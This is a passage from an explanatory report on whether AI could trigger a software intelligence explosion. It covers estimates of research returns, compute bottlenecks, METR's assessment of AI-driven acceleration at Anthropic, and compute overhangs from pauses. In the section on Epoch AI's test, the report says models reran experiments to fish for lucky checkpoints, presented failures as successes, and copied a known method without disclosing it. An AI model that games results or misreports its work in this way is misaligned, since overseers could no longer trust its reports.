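| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | Under 3 months |

At 3-fold a year, one of the lower estimates of recent software progress, a 1,000-fold gain would take human researchers more than six years.

The one-month starting point is Eth and Davidson's illustration. They estimate that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guess that millions of automated researchers could cut that to a month or two. The starting speed can matter as much as r. An r below 1 rules out an explosion, but efficiency could still jump. With r at 0.9 and a first doubling in three days, each doubling would take longer than the last, yet efficiency would still double about 30 times in the first year, which Eth and Davidson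 count as about five years of progress at the recent rate.

### Estimating r from human research

Researchers can estimate r before research is automated, because it is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In image recognition, the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by counting the authors who published on the subject, and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (the kind of planning problem Grötschel described), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that check logical conditions.

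None of these is a language model, so Eth and Davidson adjust the figures. They multiply them by up to two to account for improvements made after pre-training, and perhaps by two again because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. That gives an r of about 1 to 4. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and automated researchers in this scenario would not. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60% if chips stayed fixed and nobody intervened, but say they hesitated to give a number. The adjustments are guesses, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold.

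Another problem is that Epoch AI's image-recognition figure is for training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run them. That compute may fall only by the square root of the fall in training compute, which would halve r. Eth and Davidson reply that training and running efficiency have improved at nearly the same rate in practice. OpenAI found that image-recognition models doubled in efficiency every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running. Developers can also use a training gain to build a more capable model, which may help research more than extra copies would.

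In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a newer calculation, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider the period before full automation. They put r at about 1, because software progress, research staff and experimental compute have each been growing roughly 3-fold a year. They estimate that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capability index. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research productivity, which takes a gain of about 15% per point. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, so doubling efficiency makes research only about one and a half times as productive. They think the gain per point is rising, but their estimate relies on engineers' own reports of how much faster they work.

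Tadepalli models AI research as a set of tasks that can't substitute for one another, so until every task is automated, the work only humans can do soon limits how much extra copies of an AI can add. Making the software more efficient then helps less and less unless it also becomes capable of taking over some of that work. On this view, a method that made today's models a hundred times cheaper to run would do less to start an explosion than one that let them do the last few parts of a researcher's job.

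### How far the gains could run

A fixed set of chips can't become infinitely efficient, so r must fall to zero as software approaches some limit. Eth and Davidson argue that this limit is probably far above human level. The largest training runs already use far more computation than a person's brain does while growing up, and they see no reason to think human brains are the best possible learners.

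Davidson estimates that the physical limits are about ten orders of magnitude away and assumes that r falls evenly to zero along the way. Starting from 1.7, r would fall by 0.17 with each tenfold gain. Human researchers would cover part of the distance before AI took over, so Davidson's median estimate of r at the moment of automation is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

On those assumptions, the acceleration would be short, because r would start at 1.2 and fall below 1 after a gain of about fifteenfold. Each doubling would then take longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month, a 1,000-fold gain would take about 14 months, compared with six if r stayed at 1.2. That would still fit several years of ordinary progress into little more than one. If r stayed high for longer and dropped only near the limit, the 1,000-fold gain would take closer to six months. The figure of ten orders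 of magnitude is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it.

A loop can also stall early because AI improves only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues describe a program that needs two steps, where total compute is the sum of both. If each step takes half the compute and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the whole program becomes only about twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Growth would likely come in spurts, each stalling when further gains depend on something AI can't yet improve.

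### When experiments need chips

AI research takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. With a fixed stock of chips, a million automated researchers might wait for the same results as a thousand. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and compute. If σ is above 1, a lab can make up for scarce compute with enough extra thought, but if it is below 1, total research effort has a ceiling. If labour and compute count equally at the start and σ is 0.5, an unlimited number of researchers would do only twice as much as the lab does now. With σ at 0.8, they would do 16 times as much, which could still allow a year of very fast progress.

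Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when σ is below 1, the loop can explode only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would set off an explosion on their own. They find this implausible.

They tried to measure σ using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labs responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. A simple version of the analysis gave a σ of 2.58.

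A lab may need experiments close in size to its leading models more than it needs raw compute. As the models grew, the price of such experiments rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

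The second estimate depends on a doubtful assumption. Labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. They calculate the number of near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so this number never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The one-third ratio may also be far too low. Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

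Setting σ to exactly 1, an intermediate assumption, gives a less extreme answer. Whitfill and colleagues use figures for OpenAI from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which labour and compute together had a return of about 0.95 and labour accounted for about two thirds of it. If only labour can grow, r is about 0.64, and each doubling takes nearly 50% longer than the last.

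Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments at that size. This helps as long as such experiments remain informative. But a lab that uses its efficiency gains to build more capable models will probably need larger experiments too, and its chips can then run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

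Their better reply is that good researchers need fewer large experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and compare the result with those of all earlier experiments. They could also concentrate on work that takes little compute, such as prompting, short additional training, and tools built around a finished model. Barnett's list of innovations that needed little hardware supports this, though small experiments are most likely to miss gains that depend on scale.

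### Training time and crowded research

Training a new model takes months no matter how fast the researchers work, but Eth and Davidson argue that a lab could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. With a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train the next model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective compute.

Suppose each run takes k times as long as the one before. If the first takes two months, the total time for any number of runs stays below

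2 / (1 − k) months

That is 20 months if k is 0.9, and eight months if it is 0.75. But a lab has to use the same efficiency gains both to shorten its training runs and to keep r above 1. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the period between automated research and strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. So retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, and a delay of some months could be valuable to everyone outside the lab.

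Dividing the work may be harder. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

The usual models allow for some waste when many people work at once, but they assume that each doubling of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion. Eth and Davidson, for example, expect automated researchers to get in one another's way less than people do. Trammell argues that at any moment there is a maximum amount of research effort that a field can absorb, and that only better tools for dividing and combining work can raise it. What happens then depends on how fast those tools improve:

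- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the explosion goes ahead as in the simple model.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation raises the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

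A field has a maximum rate of progress partly because some experiments can't start until others finish, and partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to duplicate work because they share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

This argument has good replies too. New copies of an AI need no training period and can share code and records instantly, so Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in coordination when AI takes over from people. Developers might eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. An AI could also get better at choosing experiments, which would speed up research without adding researchers. Nobody has measured how fast the maximum rises, so Trammell's argument makes historical estimates of r less conclusive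 but doesn't show that an explosion won't happen.

### Progress that came from scale

In the simple model, research effort produces all the gains in efficiency. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that some of these gains depend on scale. They came partly from larger training runs and would mostly stop if the number of chips were fixed, but models of the explosion attribute them to research alone, or to research and the compute for experiments.

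The effect on r could be large. Suppose research effort has been growing 3-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. The estimate of r then depends on which rate of software progress we put into the formula:

| Software progress | Basis | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | Pre-training at small scale | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold a year | Pre-training at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold a year | The 2024 estimate for language models | 1.0 |
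| 10-fold a year | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues take the first two rates from the MIT FutureTech study. Even these values of r are probably higher than r would be in an explosion on fixed chips, because the 3-fold growth in effort includes growth in experimental compute.

Of Ho's two corrections, faster software progress raises r and dependence on scale lowers it. Ho leans against expecting an explosion but puts the chance of roughly five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. Automated researchers might not need larger training runs if they could keep improving models by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Nobody knows how much this could improve models, or whether it would also work better at larger scale.

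### A philosopher's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis depends on assumptions about growth that its supporters haven't justified. Supporters predict that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often stops. For example, a well-known 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

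Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but for less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, so the industry had to spend far more to keep improving chips at the same pace. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't change this, because the problems themselves would be just as hard.

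The model already includes this effect, though. r can be well above 1 even as research productivity falls, and chips are the best example. Davidson estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about five to seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Eth and Davidson think those figures may be somewhat too high, because some of the gains came from factories improving through practice. But even a much lower figure would leave chips far above the threshold.

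Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. If intelligence behaves the same way, more efficient software would raise it only slowly. This is a serious objection to the idea that AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent. It is a weaker objection to the loop itself, because a company can use a tenfold efficiency gain to run ten times as many AI researchers of the same ability, as long as there is useful work for them all.

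Thorstad is most persuasive on how long the acceleration would have to last. One period of fast growth is weak evidence of what happens several orders of magnitude later, and a single bottleneck can be enough to stop the growth. If nine tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times as fast. But the jump that could come from an algorithmic overhang is much smaller than the event Thorstad has in mind. Gains of a hundredfold or a thousandfold in a year would compress several years of recent progress without making AI godlike.

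### Forecasts and experiments

One influential forecast appears to contradict all this. Whitfill and colleagues asked how far a slowdown in the growth of compute would delay longer time horizons. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is the compute a company uses for experiments, and β and λ are constants. Since time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons. Under OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model forecasts that AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the delay is seven years.

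The equation for algorithms leaves out research labour, so if a company added a million AI researchers without adding chips, A would grow no faster. Because the model rules out an explosion by assumption, its forecast can't be evidence against one. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their model as accurate only while compute is the bottleneck, or until an explosion begins.

They tested part of the model by checking that time horizons rise with training compute at about the same rate in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. That supports their assumption about the effect of extra training compute, but it isn't evidence about where better algorithms come from. In an appendix, they add human staff to the model, and halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assume that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year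 whatever happens to the software, so the feedback loop is still missing. Their projected dates are also outdated, because they assumed time horizons would keep doubling every seven months, and the trend for reasoning models is steeper.

Historical data can't easily settle the question, because the leading labs hired more people and bought more compute at the same time. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

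Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, but labs could reduce the cost by replacing some of the people with AI agents. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. That would measure how well AI researchers can divide a task, but small models take little compute to train, so the results would be much weaker evidence about research in which every experiment needs thousands of chips.

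## Is AI already speeding up its own research, and could outsiders tell?

No company has published an experiment of the kind Cunningham and colleagues propose, but staff from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work.

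METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

### Two years of progress in one

The evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

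The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8 times, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how hard the tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

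The rise might also be a one-time jump. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, its previous largest. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at public models can argue that Mythos caused a jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, but that this is hard to maintain once unreleased models are included. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew the graph without Anthropic's mid-sized models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits well. If so, part of the doubling came from building a bigger model, and that part won't repeat every year.

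METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one employee thought hiring was the biggest cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Experimental compute is a different matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt:

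software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

If AI triples research labour and the company triples experimental compute to match, software progress triples, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. AI could also be credited with the compute's contribution, because it made the extra compute worth buying, but only labour's contribution would carry over to a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips is fixed.

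This weakens one of the lessons that Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, draws from the study. Davidson argues that progress has already doubled without running into a compute bottleneck, and that this rules out the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra chips. If experimental compute was growing quickly at the same time, the doubling is a poor test of that view. Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later. He says the study made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

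### What a doubling requires of researchers

If AI were doubling overall progress, it would be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) derives this step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through both more training compute and better methods. If the two have contributed equally and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and experimental compute. If these matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner,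 so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the labour increase needed today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal polls on the company's chat system in October, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since people voted with emoji reactions. People can also honestly report a large gain that has little effect on research. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, it asked how much more value they created with AI, because asking how much faster they worked can give a misleading answer. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken days by hand, but might never have built it without AI.

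The volume of code has the same problem. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. It also reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI.

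Two researchers drew different conclusions from figures like these. Kwa (2026), of METR, found that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt argued that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic valued its AI as much as having staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He thought that very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate.

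METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used an experiment instead of self-reports. It randomly assigned participants to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot on a pure optimisation task with a clear score. Because it compared two AI models, it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

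### Other companies and other measures

The evidence from Google is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen steadily. DeepMind credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. Seven weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported. He may have been describing newer work, or a contribution too recent to affect the index's trend.

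*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that public models can handle, double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. They were already doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so they are growing only about 11% faster than before. Epoch AI's public index has kept to its pace of about 15 points a year. The clearest sign that the pace of progress has doubled therefore comes from data that only insiders had.

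Time horizons are an imperfect measure of small changes in the speed of AI progress. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth through the easier range would look like an acceleration.

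AI also handles much shorter tasks in everyday work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths implied by public benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the trends predict. The ratios depend on how Naam matched models to benchmark scores, and tasks inside a company depend on context that a benchmark task supplies in full. But the growth rate matters more for this debate than the level, and slow growth on real research tasks fits poorly with rapid automation.

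Forecasters have mostly given more weight to METR's finding. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The group's members give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast relies mainly on the estimated speed-up at a single company, so it should not count as separate support for METR's result.

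### More code, the same ideas

Suppose a researcher needs two days to program an experiment, a day to think of it and interpret the results, and two days to wait for the training run. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the five days become 3.2, and the researcher tests ideas about 1.6 times as fast. The researcher could start several experiments at once, but each needs its own chips.

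Faster coding also helps only with ideas that somebody has. One employee told METR that people at Anthropic used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more. A lab that goes from testing ten variations on the Transformer a month to testing a hundred will find the good ones sooner, but it may get no closer to a learning method that neither its staff nor its models have thought of. In that case, faster coding would speed up the steady gains in tuning and data but leave the kind of algorithmic overhang Byrnes describes unchanged.

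The figures for code, the pilot on fine-tuning and the time horizons mainly concern engineering. The doubling at Anthropic covers the whole process, including any new methods the company found, but METR could not publish a breakdown of the gains. It reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life".

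Epoch AI directly tested whether AI can discover better training methods. Its researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing method, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked for a new method that did better (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

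On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after correcting for how much slower it made training. Sol seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' write-ups presented the results as successes, so a person would have to check everything.

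Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, but they didn't match it either. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but stopped after several failed experiments. This suggests that models have trouble both coming up with research ideas and carrying them out.

The test covers one invention, and the comparison favours people because Epoch AI chose a method that had already worked. Many human teams given 3,000 GPU-hours and told to match a successful paper would also fail. The 15% score is weak evidence about what models will do in a year, since Owen and Bye say that recent models are already far better at this than those of a year earlier. AI has also found things in mathematics that experts missed, but training results, unlike checked proofs, are noisy enough that researchers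 can mistake luck for progress.

Results on judgment support the same conclusion. METR staff scored new evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on tasks taken from its own work. Choosing a line of research is more like these tasks than like a benchmark with an answer key.

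### What outsiders can see

People who expect gradual progress have good reason to think they would notice it. The price of a given level of performance keeps falling, and smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights score about the same on cybersecurity as the leading closed models from six or seven months earlier. Anyone can test a released model, and companies that publish their methods, as DeepSeek did with R1, reveal roughly what others had been doing.

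A large jump would be obvious at that point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 index points, so a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 100 would add about 30 points in a single model, or two years of progress at the recent public rate. By comparison, two versions of one model differ by less than two points in the data on Anthropic.

All of these measures lag, however. Prices and small models show how cheaply people can reproduce an old capability, but they are weak evidence of the best capability that exists. OpenAI developed reasoning training privately before outsiders could measure it. Companies use new models internally before release, and may never release some of them. The most informative dates METR obtained were when each unreleased model became available to most Anthropic employees, because those dates put the unreleased models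 on the same timeline as the public ones.

Outsiders find it especially hard to measure changes in method. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change them by nearly a factor of ten. Ho's range, for example, runs from 2- to 50-fold a year, or from one doubling a year to 5.6. The rate could double, as METR thinks it may have at Anthropic, and stay well inside that range.

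METR saw Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress, but the company redacted them, along with key intermediate measures and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. The redactions covered most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check its conclusion. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify. If the details would speed up rivals, those rivals could get more out of chips they already own, which would be a modest algorithmic overhang spread across the industry. We can't infer such an overhang if Anthropic's reason was mostly commercial caution.

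METR's access had other limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions might cause METR to lose access in future.

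### The August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version, which METR read, had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that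 they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met its threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. That was almost four months after the date METR had examined. At the faster pace, four months brings about as much progress as eight months did before.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

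### Signs of a jump

A fast trend and a jump would leave different traces, but most of the early ones are inside companies. The table compares them.

| Sign | On a fast trend | In a jump | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each new efficiency gain | Many gains of 1.2- to 2-fold | One gain of perhaps 100-fold, or many in a few weeks | The company, and evaluators inside it if it agrees |
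| Loss against compute in small test runs | Same slope, slightly lower line | A much steeper line | The company |
| Scores of models in internal use | Steady rise between releases | One model far above the line | The company and inside evaluators, then everyone at release |
| Training compute behind a new model | Rises along with the score | Barely changes while the score leaps | The company; outsiders can make a rough estimate |
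| Kinds of task that improve | Mostly those a program can check | Unfamiliar and hard-to-check tasks as well | Anyone who can use the model |
| Use of chips | Many experiments at once | Experiments stop and one project takes over | The company, and partly its cloud supplier |
| Rivals and prices | Rivals catch up within months | The gap keeps widening | Everyone, but months late |

Several of these signs can give false alarms. Mythos scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend partly because it was a larger model, which is why the training compute behind a score matters. Tighter limits on customers might mean a company has moved its chips to a new method, but in spring 2026 they came from a shortage. The method Ho and colleagues used to find accelerations in public scores also often detects ones that didn't happen.

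The slope of loss against compute would probably give the earliest warning, because a lab can measure it before committing to a large run. It is also the kind of result a company has most reason to keep secret. An evaluator with METR's access could ask to see it and at least say publicly whether a new method had departed from the trend, without describing the method.

That arrangement depends on the discovery happening where evaluators are present. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI would need only a few chips and that its makers might not deploy it before it became dangerous, a small group could discover it without placing an unusual chip order, launching a product or having an outside evaluator present.

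## Do pauses and compute limits prevent a jump or store one up?

If outsiders can't count on seeing a jump coming, governments might try to prevent one by limiting the compute developers can use. A common objection is that the limit would itself cause a jump. While it lasted, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving their methods. When it ended, developers could use the added chips and better methods all at once.

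### Chips and ideas pile up

Shulman and Sandberg made a similar argument in 2010, except that missing software holds AI back instead of a law. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used this reasoning to explain why he preferred AGI to arrive sooner. Less of a compute overhang would have built up by then, so the takeoff would probably be slower and people would have more time to adapt. The same reasoning implies that making chips quickly is dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plan to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

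As a rough calculation, suppose that without a pause the compute used in the largest training runs would keep growing 5-fold a year, and that methods become 3 times as efficient each year. If governments banned all new training for two years and nothing else changed, the first run afterwards could use 25 times the compute and methods 9 times as efficient, a 225-fold rise in effective compute. If governments only capped the size of runs for those two years, developers would use the better methods in the meantime, and the jump at the end would be 25-fold.

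Without a pause, developers would have reached the same level over two years, with several models along the way for people to test and get used to.

### Resume or catch up?

That calculation assumes that progress catches up completely. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers get around it, and if they can then return to roughly where they would have been without it.

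Alternatively, progress could resume at its old rate, so that a two-year pause leaves AI two years behind for good. Stein-Perlman suggests imagining a training run of GPT-4's size in 2018. If it would have produced a model nearly as good as GPT-4, compute was what mattered and catching up is easy. If the model would have been much worse, the years of practice mattered too. He thinks the truth is in between, but doesn't know where.

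He gives several reasons to expect less than a full recovery. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investors, researchers and data, which help to build the next ones. AI tools speed up research too, and this effect has grown a great deal since 2023 if METR is right about Anthropic. A ban on new models would stop those tools from improving, though developers could keep using existing ones. Heninger looked for bursts of catch-up growth in other technologies and found no clear example, which also suggests that the recovery would be incomplete.

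How a limit ends matters as much as how long it lasts. It might lapse on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might drop it after a rival's success. Stein-Perlman recommends planning the end in advance, for example by raising a ceiling gradually. In the two-year example, developers would have room for a 25-fold increase when the cap began to rise, and their capacity would still be growing 5-fold a year. A cap that rose 10-fold a year would take between four and five years to catch up with that capacity. Progress would be faster than normal during that time, but there would be no single leap.

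Even a partial jump could be harmful if it came when AI was close to being dangerous. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable then, because safety researchers can study powerful models and governments can see what they are dealing with.

### Would anyone keep buying chips?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 essay, answers people who think a pause would do more harm than good. They have to assume both that researchers learn most about making AI safe from nearly superhuman models, and that progress would rebound so quickly after a pause that researchers would have less time to study such models than without a pause. The essay disputes the second assumption.

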